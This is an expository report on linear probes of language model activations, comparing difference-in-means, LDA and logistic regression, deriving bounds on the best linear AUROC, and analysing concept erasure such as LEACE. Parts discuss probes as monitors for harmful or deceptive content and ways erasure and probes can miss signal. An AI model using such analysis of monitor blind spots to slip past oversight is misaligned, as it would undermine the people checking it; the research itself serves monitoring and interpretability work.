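# Upper bounds on how much of a property can be read linearly from model activations

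## What it means for a property to be linearly readable

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and works on them layer by layer until it produces the next word. Linear probing is a family of methods for finding out what information those numbers contain. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful, and looks for a weighted sum of the numbers that is high when the property holds and low when it does not. If such a sum exists, the property is linearly readable from the model.

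Weighted sums are useful for AI safety work partly because they add almost no computation to running a model. Researchers also fit a simple weighted sum using human labels and treat its score as the most that any weighted sum could recover. This conflates several claims, and we need some definitions to separate them.

### Activations and labels

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, describe it with an equation equivalent to r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + o(ℓ), where r(ℓ) is the vector that layer ℓ receives and o(ℓ) is what the layer adds. The vector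 has the same number of entries, d, at every layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, examined 29 models with d ranging from 512 to 5,120.

The direction fitted for a concept depends heavily on the layer. Henry fitted a direction for each of 17 concepts at the start and at the end of the stretch of layers in which the concept takes shape. The cosine between the two directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, averaged 0.285 over 493 pairings of concept and model. So a claim about readability holds only for one extraction protocol, meaning a layer, a token position, a way of pooling several positions into one vector, and a prompt format.

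Labels mark each example as positive (it has the property) or negative. In this report, the labels define the property, and that definition can differ from the usual meaning of the property's name. In Henry's data, only about 63% of human ratings accepted the deception pairs as valid, because the negative sentences tended to express the opposite of deception instead of just lacking it. A direction fitted to such pairs contrasts deception with its opposite. A probe still separates the pairs perfectly, so the mismatch can't be detected from its score.

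### Linear readouts and how researchers fit them

A linear readout scores an activation h with a weight vector w and a constant b:

s(h) = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A linear probe is a linear readout whose weights come from labelled activations. It is restricted to weighted sums because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, a more powerful probe may learn the task by itself, and its success would then reflect the probe more than the activations.

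The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Average the activations of the positive examples to get μ₊, average the negative ones to get μ₋, and subtract:

Δ = μ₊ − μ₋

The weights are then Δ, so the score is Δ·h. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. It requires no optimisation. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, passes the score through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to get a probability, and chooses the w and b that make the examples' labels most probable.

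For example, suppose activations had only two components, and the data were two positives, (3, 5) and (3, −1), and two negatives, (1, 3) and (1, −3). The means are μ₊ = (3, 2) and μ₋ = (1, 0), so Δ = (2, 2). The first positive scores 2×3 + 2×5 = 16, the second scores 4, and the negatives score 8 and −4. Dividing a score by the length of Δ, about 2.83, gives the geometric projection, which is the point's distance along the direction of Δ. The score of 16 becomes about 5.66, and the ranking of the examples doesn't change.

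### Measuring a readout

A probe with 5,120 weights can separate almost any labelling of a few thousand points, including a random one. Its score on the examples used to fit it therefore means little, so researchers keep some examples back for testing. Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes on a random 80% of a dataset and tested them on the remaining 20%, which gives a held-out score. They also tested probes on datasets of another kind, with different topics or with negated sentences, which gives a transfer score. A high transfer score is usually harder to achieve. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, makes a similar distinction. It uses the term "weak decodability" only for success on data from the training distribution, and tests the stronger kind by altering the inputs on which the property depends.

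Accuracy, the share of examples on the correct side of a threshold, depends on the threshold chosen. AUROC avoids this by measuring the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the example above, the positive scores higher in three of the four positive–negative pairs (the exception is the positive at 4 and the negative at 8), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, since reversing the sign of the weights turns 0.1 into 0.9.

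A monitor for mostly harmless traffic needs a stricter measure than AUROC. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of positives caught when the threshold flags 1% of negatives, or 100 false alarms per 10,000 harmless requests. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of only about 50% at 1% FPR.

### A short history of probing

Linear probes became a general tool for studying neural networks about ten years ago. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many layers of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they listed. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, so the error fell because deeper layers arrange the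 information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Even an untrained network can do some of this rearranging. On handwritten digits, passing the image through a network with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without using labels, with the aim of handling questions that people cannot reliably judge. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each yes-no question with both answers and trains a linear readout, followed by σ, to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one, with a penalty for assigning one half to each. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. Logistic regression with labels, listed in the results table as "LR (Ceiling)", reached 83.7%.

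Marks and Tegmark then drew attention to the difference in means. Using simple true and false statements and the LLaMA-2 models, they found that it transferred to new datasets about as well as logistic regression and CCS, except in the smallest model. They also shifted activations along each direction to test whether the model's output would change between true and false. With directions fitted on statements about cities, the shift from false to true in the 13-billion-parameter model had 77% of the full effect for the difference in means and 13% for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later examined how a linear split between true and false can arise. In the one-layer transformer built for that paper, it arises because true statements tend to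 appear near other true ones in the training text.

Such interventions address a separate question from readability, because a property can be readable from activations without affecting the model's output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves this by constructing a case where a readout recovers a property, but changing that property does not change the classifier's output distribution.

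### Three claims called an upper bound

In its strict sense, an upper bound on linear readability is a mathematical maximum. Fix a population of activations and write A(w) for the AUROC that weights w would achieve on it with unlimited data. The linear optimum is the largest value over all possible weights:

A* = max over w of A(w)

Strictly, A* is a supremum, since no single w may attain it. By definition, no linear readout can beat A* on that population. If the four points in the example were the whole population, A* would be 1, because the weights (1, 0) give both positives a score of 3 and both negatives a score of 1, while the difference in means got 0.75.

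Burns and colleagues used "ceiling" in a different, empirical sense. They called logistic regression a ceiling because it uses labelled data and the competing methods do not, so the term refers to a comparison between two fitting procedures. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) still uses the word this way, including a "Supervised probe (ceiling)" to gauge how much performance a method loses by doing without supervision. The comparison is informative, but an unlabelled method can still beat the supervised one. On the four points, a method that arrived at (1, 0), by luck or by good design, would beat the supervised difference in means. The competing method need not be a linear readout either. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a mutually consistent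 set of labels instead of a direction, and reports 77% accuracy on school mathematics problems, against 67% for CCS.

The strongest claim is one of absence, where a researcher fits a direction with labels, sees it fail, and concludes that the property is not linearly readable, or even that the model does not represent it. Concluding that the property is not linearly readable requires A* to be near chance, which a failed fit does not establish. Concluding that the model does not represent it also requires that no nonlinear readout would work, and there are clear cases where a nonlinear readout works much better than a linear one. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. The output stage got about 95% of answers right, so the answers were available in the activations and the model was using them, but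 a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20% right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner case, in which two rarely active features share a single dimension. The best linear readout explains at most half of the variance of each feature, while a readout that can also set negative values to zero explains nearly all of it as the features become rarer.

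*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) calls a result below the threshold a "decode null", meaning that this instrument did not detect the property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that if a truth probe was fit without labelled deceptive examples, a score below chance does not by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth.

### Why a fitted score bounds the optimum from below

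The trouble with reading a probe's score as a maximum is one of direction. Fitting produces one particular set of weights, ŵ. Since A* is the largest value over all weights, ŵ included,

A(ŵ) ≤ A*

A held-out score estimates the left-hand side. Apart from sampling error, the linear optimum is at least as high as this score, but the score puts no upper limit on it. The same inequality applies to decoding brain activity. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) notes that a decoding model gives only a lower bound on how sensitive a neural response is to a stimulus, partly because the decoder may be too simple to capture the true relationship.

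An upper bound needs an argument that covers every w, such as a theorem about how the activations are distributed. The one easy case is when a supervised reference scores close to the maximum. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a reference that scores 0.99 on ample held-out data is within about 0.01 of the optimum. The inequality matters most for middling and low scores, which are the ones used to claim that a property is absent.

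Researchers have decent reasons to use supervised directions as ceilings. CCS can only work if some direction separates true from false, and a supervised probe is the most direct way to check that one exists. When both methods use the same activations and the same form of readout, the gap between them also gives some indication of how much performance is lost without labels, which is what Canavan and colleagues wanted to know. Logistic regression also has a convex loss, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio relied on this when they assumed that their probes reflect "the currently optimal thing that can be done with the features present". The assumption is reasonable with plenty of data, but the weights that minimise the logistic loss may not give the highest AUROC or the highest TPR at 1% FPR.

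If the difference in means, logistic regression and CCS all reach about the same accuracy, as they did in the larger LLaMA-2 models, a much better direction seems less likely to exist, though they could all have missed one. Alain and Bengio wrote that a researcher who wants better intuition about a model should not worry too much about how close the probes are to optimal. That closeness does matter for certifying that a property is absent. For the difference in means, it depends on the shape of the activations' spread around their averages, which the method ignores.

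## How a difference in means compares with the best linear readout

The means of two classes can be far apart along a direction while the classes still overlap almost completely, if the activations vary widely enough along it. With some assumptions about this variation, we can calculate the best linear readout exactly and see how far the difference in means falls short of it.

### The best direction for a given scatter

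Let Σ be the within-class covariance, a d × d matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each activation component around the class mean, and its other entries measure how strongly each pair of components varies together. Assume for now that both classes have the same Σ and that activations within each class vary in every direction, so Σ has an inverse.

With weights w, the average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δ, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw, which is a single number. The separation of w is the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations:

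d′(w) = |w·Δ| / √(wᵀΣw)

Doubling w doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so d′ depends only on the direction of w.

The largest possible value follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Let Σ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and let Σ^(−½) be its inverse. The two cancel, so we can insert them between w and Δ:

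|w·Δ| = |(Σ^½ w)·(Σ^(−½) Δ)| ≤ √(wᵀΣw) × √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)

Dividing by √(wᵀΣw) gives

d′(w) ≤ D, where D = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)

This upper bound holds for every w, and the two sides are equal when Σ^½ w and Σ^(−½) Δ point the same way, which happens at w = Σ⁻¹Δ. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates Σ from labelled examples and uses Σ⁻¹Δ as its weights.

Getting from D to an AUROC takes one more assumption, that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Draw one positive and one negative at random. The difference between their scores then has mean w·Δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so the chance that the positive scores higher is Φ(d′(w)/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Since Φ only ever increases, the direction with the largest d′ also has the largest AUROC:

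A* = Φ(D/√2)

In this setting, the log-odds that an example is positive are a weighted sum of its components, with weights Σ⁻¹Δ. With unlimited data, logistic regression would therefore find the same direction as LDA, and no nonlinear readout could rank the examples better.

If the two Gaussian classes have different covariances, the formula for the best linear AUROC still holds with Σ as their average, but a nonlinear readout may do better. If the classes aren't Gaussian, D is still an upper bound on d′, but d′ no longer determines the AUROC. For example, in the four points used earlier to illustrate AUROC, the first component doesn't vary within either class, so D is infinite, which is consistent with the perfect score of the weights (1, 0). For the difference in means, the Gaussian formula gives an AUROC of 0.83, but the actual value is 0.75.

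### A worked example

Suppose Δ = (2, 1) and Σ is diagonal with entries 16 and 0.25. The class means then differ by 2 in the first component, where the standard deviation is 4, and by 1 in the second, where the standard deviation is 0.5.

The difference in means uses the weights (2, 1). The average scores differ by 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, and their variance is 4×16 + 1×0.25 = 64.25, so the standard deviation is about 8.02. That makes d′ about 0.62 and the AUROC about 0.67. Almost all of the variance comes from the first component, which gets the larger weight because the averages are further apart there.

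The best weights are Σ⁻¹Δ = (2/16, 1/0.25) = (0.125, 4), which put 32 times as much weight on the second component as on the first. This direction is about 62 degrees from the difference in means. D is √(4/16 + 1/0.25) = √4.25, about 2.06, and the AUROC is about 0.93. The gap between the two readouts is even larger for a monitor at 1% FPR, where the difference in means catches about 4% of positives and the best readout catches about 40%.

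Discarding the first component would already give 0.92, so treating 0.67 as the ceiling would wrongly suggest that the property is barely readable from these activations.

The result for the difference in means also depends on the units. Dividing the first component by 4 and the second by 0.5 changes Δ to (0.5, 2) and Σ to the identity matrix, which raises the score of the difference in means from 0.67 to 0.93. Any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the information in the activations and leaves D unchanged. A routine normalisation step can therefore change a supervised reference even when D stays the same. Rescaling each component separately is enough in this example only because the components are uncorrelated. In general, the activations must be whitened, which means transforming them by Σ^(−½). LDA amounts to a difference in means on whitened activations.

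### When the difference in means is optimal, and how far it can fall short

The difference in means reaches D when Σ⁻¹Δ points along Δ, which requires only that Δ be an eigenvector of Σ. This is always true if Σ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the scatter is the same in every direction. It can also be true when the scatter in the other directions is arbitrarily uneven. For example, the difference in means is optimal if Σ is diagonal and the classes differ in only one component.

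For any other Δ, the fraction of the best separation that it achieves is

d′(Δ)/D = ΔᵀΔ / √((ΔᵀΣΔ)(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ))

The Kantorovich inequality puts a floor under this fraction. Let κ be the condition number of Σ, which is the variance in the direction of greatest scatter divided by the variance in the direction of least scatter. Then

d′(Δ)/D ≥ 2√κ/(1 + κ)

The worst case occurs when Δ lies halfway between those two directions. In the worked example κ is 16/0.25 = 64, so the floor is 16/65, or about 0.25, and the fraction achieved is 0.30. The floor drops quickly as the scatter becomes less even. For Gaussian classes whose best linear readout has an AUROC of 0.99, the guarantee is as follows.

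| Condition number κ | Guaranteed share of D | Lowest possible AUROC of the difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

Turned around, the inequality does what a fitted score cannot do alone, which is to limit the linear optimum from above:

D ≤ d′(Δ) × (1 + κ)/(2√κ)

With κ = 64, the difference in means in the worked example implies that no linear readout can exceed an AUROC of about 0.96. The best linear readout reaches 0.93, so the bound is fairly tight.

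I doubt that this helps much in practice, though.

The guarantee requires the true value of κ, the condition number of Σ, but anyone who knows Σ well enough to calculate κ could calculate D directly. With fewer examples than components, the estimated Σ has zero variance in some directions, so its condition number is infinite and the guaranteed share is zero.

### Measured gaps

Real class differences need not lie in the worst direction, so the size of the shortfall has to be measured. Henry compared the difference in means with LDA and logistic regression on 17 concepts in six models of roughly one to three billion parameters, for a total of 102 combinations. Within each combination, all three methods used the same layer, the same 400 training sentences and the same 100 held-out sentences. The sentences came in pairs that were minimal edits of each other. Henry kept both sentences of a pair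 on the same side of the split so that a fitted probe could not gain from having seen a near-copy of a test sentence.

| Method | Mean held-out AUROC | Mean gain over the difference in means where it scored at least 0.99 (54 combinations) | Mean gain where it scored below 0.95 (22 combinations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.965 | – | – |
| LDA | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Logistic regression | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.119 |

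The median gap between logistic regression and the difference in means was only 0.008, but more than three quarters of the total gap came from the 22 combinations in which the difference in means did worst. A typical result therefore gives little warning of where the method fails. The failures clustered on deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation, some of which matter for safety. For the last three, logistic regression scored at or above its overall average, so a weighted sum of the activations could read the concept well, but the difference in means used different weights.

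Deception was the one concept on which both methods did worse than usual. The difference in means averaged 0.880 and logistic regression 0.976, and logistic regression did not reach a perfect score in any of the six models. Henry suspects the labels, because a probe with more weights than training examples should be able to separate the classes. But such a probe can still fail on held-out sentences if it had too few examples or if the concept isn't fully linear at that layer. The deception pairs also have a known flaw, which is that their negatives tend to express the opposite of deception. This can't fully explain the result, because human raters accepted the causation pairs at about the same low rate and logistic regression still did well on causation. Labelling errors remain possible, since an earlier version of the dataset had the labels reversed in about 72% of its pairs on data exfiltration.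 Henry leaves the question open and recommends an audit.

Henry calls the difference in means "unsupervised", but computing it requires knowing which sentence in each pair expresses the concept, the same information logistic regression needs. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using labels, and doesn't test Henry's conclusion that the difference in means recovers roughly 97% of supervised performance when labels are unavailable. The 97% is also a ratio of AUROCs, so a readout at chance would score about 50%. If the classes were Gaussian with equal covariance, the average AUROCs of 0.965 for the difference in means and 0.998 for logistic regression would correspond to detecting about 59% and 96% of positives at a 1% false positive rate.

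These figures come from the second version of a single-author preprint, dated August 2026, which withdraws several claims made in the first. The random seed used to draw the sentence pairs is lost, so a repeat would give slightly different numbers. The fitted probes could also have overfit, because they had only 400 examples for at least 2,048 components, but this doesn't undermine the main finding because the scores were measured on held-out data.

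Henry also tested delta-PCA, which subtracts the negative activation from the positive one in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences have the largest mean square. The difference in means beat it by only 0.0071 AUROC at one choice of layer and 0.0045 at another. Neither method corrects for Σ, so they can agree and both be far from the optimum. In the worked example, with positives and negatives paired at random, delta-PCA would score about 0.64, close to the 0.67 of the difference in means but far below the optimum of 0.93.

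### Why researchers still use it

One reason is that Σ is hard to estimate. For activations with 2,048 components, Δ has 2,048 entries, while Σ has about 2.1 million distinct ones. A few hundred examples are too few to estimate those accurately, and errors in the directions of least scatter affect the readout most, because Σ⁻¹ gives those directions the most weight.

The difference in means is usually more stable than the best linear readout, but not always. Henry split the sentence pairs for each concept in half and computed the direction separately on each half. The cosine between the two estimates averaged 0.970 in seven models but was 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B. The concepts were still readable in Gemma-2-2B, so an unstable difference in means doesn't show that a concept is missing. In a companion study that Henry cites, a probe fitted on half of the pairs in that model separated the other half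 with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.999.

Researchers may also want a direction for purposes other than detection. Marks and Tegmark described a case in which activations vary along a truth direction and along a second feature that is unrelated to truth but not at right angles to it. For example, suppose that being true adds 2 to the first component of a statement's activation. The second feature adds the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 2, to both components, and each component also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

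The difference in means is then (2, 0), which is exactly the truth direction. But its score also includes the second feature at full strength, so its AUROC is only about 0.75. The weights (1, −1) subtract the second feature out and reach about 0.98. The second component alone contains no information about truth, but it helps because it measures how much of the first component comes from the other feature. Adding (2, 0) is still the better way to make the model treat a false statement as true, because moving along (1, −1) also changes the second component, which truth does not affect. This may partly explain why the difference in means did better than logistic regression in some of Marks and Tegmark's interventions.

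*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Haufe and colleagues introduced the names "filter" and "pattern" for these two kinds of direction in neuroimaging in 2014. A filter is a set of weights for recovering a property from the measurements, like (1, −1) here. A pattern is the direction in which the measurements move when the property changes, like (2, 0). When both classes have covariance Σ, the best filter is Σ⁻¹ times the pattern. Fel and colleagues write in a caption that the two coincide only when the noise is the same in every direction. That is the condition for them to coincide for every Δ, but they also coincide for a particular Δ if it is an eigenvector of Σ.

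*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) compared the filter and the pattern in image-recognition networks. The filter came from a linear classifier, which predicts the label from the activation. The pattern came from the reverse regression, which predicts each component of the activation from the label and, for a yes-or-no label, gives the difference in means up to a constant factor. The researchers then altered images in controlled ways, such as printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how each image's activation changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to these changes, while the filter better separated images with and without the concept. The pattern was also more robust when the researchers used fewer examples or introduced labelling errors.

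The measure of closeness somewhat favours the pattern, since the average of the recorded changes is itself a difference in means. But the size of the pattern's advantage matters less here than the trade-off. Pahde and colleagues found that the direction that better describes how a concept enters the activations was the worse detector. So evidence that the difference in means is the "true" direction of a concept is not evidence that its score is an upper bound on detection.

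Describing the difference in means, Δ, as a pattern also depends on certain conditions. Fel and colleagues note that Δ estimates the concept's direction when the concept shifts activations in a fixed direction and other factors are controlled. If the harmful requests in a dataset are also longer than the harmless ones, Δ will include the effect of length.

### The worst-case argument for editing

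EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gives a different justification in a blog post about editing activations. Suppose a researcher has labels for truth, but the model relies on a related concept that doesn't quite match them, perhaps because the labelers shared some misconceptions. The researcher wants to add a vector to the activations that will strengthen the model's own concept, without knowing which direction represents it.

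The argument assumes that the best linear predictor of the model's concept, with weights β, also predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess. It also assumes that the loss used for this comparison is convex and never rises when a positive example's score goes up or a negative example's score goes down. Most standard classification losses meet these conditions, including the one used in logistic regression.

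Under these assumptions, β·Δ must be greater than zero. Suppose it isn't. Then the average score of positives is no higher than that of negatives. Replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because this never lowers the scores of positives or raises those of negatives. The result is a constant guess with a loss no higher than the original predictor's, which contradicts the first assumption.

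Adding a vector u to an activation changes the model's score for its concept by β·u. This change is positive for every β that the assumptions allow if u points along Δ, but for any other direction some allowed β makes it negative. Therefore, among vectors of the same length, the one along Δ gives the best worst-case change in the score.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, because the permitted β can be arbitrarily short and the effect can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero. It also depends on the model reading its concept linearly at the layer in question. Because the guarantee is about editing, it implies very little about how close the difference in means comes to the best linear readout. The best weights Σ⁻¹Δ always have a positive dot product with Δ, but the angle between them can be anything below 90°.

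EleutherAI notes that the difference in means has also been robust as a readout when the data change, and leaves the explanation to future work. The same proof limits linear readout most when the two class means are equal. Δ is then zero, so β·Δ cannot be positive for any β, and no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

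## What equal class means rule out, and what they leave readable

When the class means are equal, no linear readout can do better than a constant guess, whatever shape the classes have. This is the only case in which the difference in means limits every linear readout without any knowledge of the scatter.

### The theorem and its proof

*LEACE* (2023), a paper from EleutherAI and three other institutions, proves that this limit holds exactly when the means are equal. The paper studies concept erasure, which is editing activations so that a chosen family of readouts can no longer detect a concept. For linear readouts, the goal is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Logistic loss and squared error are both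 convex.

The proof that equal means imply guardedness uses the same averaging step as EleutherAI's argument about editing, but the only thing it assumes about the loss is convexity. Let L(s, y) be the loss for giving the score s to an example with label y, and let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of positives and negatives. First, split the expected loss by class:

E[L] = p₊ E[L(s(h), +) | +] + p₋ E[L(s(h), −) | −]

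Next, apply Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Within the positive class,

E[L(s(h), +) | +] ≥ L(E[s(h) | +], +)

and the same holds for the negatives. Because the readout is linear, the average score of a class is the score of its average activation, so E[s(h) | +] = w·μ₊ + b. If both classes have the same mean μ, they also have the same average score, c = w·μ + b. Putting this together,

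E[L] ≥ p₊ L(c, +) + p₋ L(c, −)

The right-hand side is the loss from guessing c for every example. The best constant guess has a loss at least as low, so no choice of w and b can beat it.

Only the third step of the proof requires linearity. For example, the proof fails for a readout that uses squares, because the class average of a squared component depends on the spread of the class as well as its mean.

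For the converse, it is enough to find one convex loss that improves whenever the means differ, and logistic loss does. The best constant guess has zero weights and gives every example the probability p₊. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is −p₊p₋Δ, where Δ is the difference in means. Unless Δ is zero, a small step along Δ lowers the loss, and this is the direction of the first step that logistic regression would take from the constant guess.

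*LEACE* lists further conditions equivalent to equal class means. One is that every linear score has the same average in both classes. The theorem therefore constrains only the average of each score, and the rest of the score's distribution can differ between the classes.

The theorem applies only if the class means are exactly equal. If they differ by just 0.01 in a component whose standard deviation is 0.001, the classes are ten standard deviations apart and a linear readout can separate them almost perfectly. The class means of measured activations are practically never exactly equal, so the theorem mainly applies after someone has edited the activations to make them equal.

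### Equal means with an AUROC of 0.9

Suppose activations have a single component. Every negative has activation 0, while a positive has +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. The positive mean is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the means are equal and the theorem applies. But if we use the activation as the score, a random positive ranks above a random negative 90% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.9. A threshold at 0.5 correctly classifies 90% of positives and all negatives, so its accuracy is 95% on balanced classes.

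These results are consistent because the two kinds of measure treat large errors differently. A convex loss such as logistic loss keeps rising as a score moves further to the wrong side, whereas accuracy and AUROC depend only on which side it is on. The readout 2h − 1, with its threshold at h = 0.5, classifies 95% of examples correctly. Its average logistic loss is about 1.25, against 0.69 for a constant guess, because the positives at −9 get a score of −19 and each have a loss of about 19.

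Moving the outlier to −99 and cutting its probability to 1% keeps the means equal and raises the AUROC to 0.99. So equal class means place no useful limit on A*, the highest AUROC any linear readout can reach.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of privacy in medical images, makes the same point about AUROC. It adds that when the classes have equal means in the fitting data, a linear probe that fully minimises a strictly convex loss gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on those data is exactly 0.5. In the example above, logistic regression would score 0.5 while the best linear AUROC is 0.9, so using the fitted probe's score as the upper bound would set the bound 0.4 too low.

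The example relies on outliers that all lie on one side. If each class is symmetric about the shared mean, as Gaussian classes are, every linear readout has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Even then, a linear readout can be useful as a monitor. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for negatives and 3 for positives. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of negatives and about 22% of positives. This is a poor detector, but it catches about 22 times as many positives as random flagging would at the same false positive rate.

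### Deleting the difference in means

The simplest way to make the means equal is to delete the direction of Δ from every activation. Let u be Δ divided by its length. The edited activation is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Deleting the component along u changes the difference between the two class means from Δ to Δ − (Δ·u)u, which is zero because Δ points along u. This single deletion is enough to make the means equal, however many components the activations have.

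In the four-point example used earlier to illustrate AUROC, deleting the direction of Δ leaves nothing for any readout, linear or otherwise, to use. The positives were (3, 5) and (3, −1), the negatives were (1, 3) and (1, −3), and Δ was (2, 2). The deletion sends both classes to the same two points, (−1, 1) and (2, −2). If we instead delete (1, 0), the direction of the perfect readout, the second components remain and still give an AUROC of 0.75.

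The next table compares the two kinds of deletion for these points and for the Gaussian example from the previous section, where Δ was (2, 1) and the variances were 16 and 0.25.

| Example | Direction deleted | AUROC of that direction | Best linear AUROC after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points | Difference in means | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Four points | Best readout | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian classes | Difference in means | 0.67 | 0.50 |
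| Gaussian classes | Best readout | 0.93 | 0.64 |

In both examples, the direction to delete is the one that detects the property worse. *LEACE* shows that, in general, multiplying activations by a matrix P and adding a constant guards a yes-or-no label exactly when PΔ = 0. Deleting a single direction by orthogonal projection meets this condition only if the direction is that of Δ. In the terms that Fel and colleagues took from neuroimaging, Δ is the pattern, and deleting the filter instead is not enough.

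The edit that gives *LEACE* its name uses both. Among all linear edits that equalise the means, it changes the activations least on average. For two classes, it is equivalent to

h′ = h − Δ × [f·(h − μ)] / (f·Δ)

where μ is now the average of all activations and f is the LDA direction, Σ⁻¹Δ. So the edit uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, and then subtracts that amount along the pattern. On the four points, it moves each activation by a squared distance of 2. Deleting Δ at right angles moves them by 6.5 on average, even when the overall average stays fixed.

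The paper tested the edit on short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model. After the edit removed one dimension, logistic regression predicted a person's gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Why a refitted probe can still beat chance

Deletion equalises the class means of the examples used to compute Δ. A probe refitted and scored on those same examples must therefore score at chance. He and colleagues point out that this result is not evidence about new data, where a refitted probe can do better than chance for several reasons.

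Error in the estimated class means is one reason the property can stay partly readable after the edit. The true difference between the means, Δ, differs a little from the estimate, and the part of it outside the deleted direction survives. After whitening, the squared length of this remaining difference grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of components in each activation vector and n is the number of examples used to fit the edit.

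The choice of metric also matters, because a readout chosen for its accuracy or AUROC can beat chance even if the population means are exactly equal, as the example with the outlier at −9 showed.

The new data may also come from a different population. If its difference in means is Δ′, deleting u leaves Δ′ − (Δ′·u)u, which is zero only when Δ′ is parallel to the old Δ. Deleting a direction computed from questions about cities may therefore leave a lot of signal in questions about medicine.

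Finally, two classes can have equal means overall but different means within subgroups. A study by He and colleagues used chest X-rays in which about 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with about 11% of those without. Suppose that, with or without a tube, a linear score averages 1 point higher when the lung has collapsed. The difference in diagnosis rates alone would then make images with a tube score 0.77 higher on average. If an edit has made the two overall averages equal, then among images with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must score 0.77 lower on average than those without. Anyone who knows the diagnosis could use this gap to infer whether there is a tube.

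They prove in general that when two yes-or-no labels are associated, no edit can equalise the means for one label both overall and within each value of the other, unless it also removes all linear signal about that other label. In their X-ray data, the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE. A harmfulness label associated with the topic of a request would have the same problem. A probe could fail on the full set of requests but still succeed on those about chemistry.

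### Deleting the direction of a fitted probe

Interpretability researchers often delete the direction that a trained probe found, instead of the difference in means, and then check whether the model still performs its task. If performance drops, they conclude that the model needed the property; otherwise, they conclude that the model did not use it. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property from the layer.

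Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption by fitting a new probe after each deletion. The experiments used small models of several architectures, each with four layers and 128 activation components. The models learned to track the parity of a string of bits, the depth of nested brackets, or the result of a series of permutations. For a transformer tracking brackets, the probe's accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. For Mamba, a model that updates a running state instead of using attention, accuracy on parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained models, the refitted probe's accuracy after one deletion was within 0.02 of the original.

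Jiang explains this with a label y that the activations store twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first component, deleting that component leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The difference in means points along (1, 1), and deleting that direction leaves (0, 0). So the experiments don't conflict with the LEACE theorem, which covers a different deletion.

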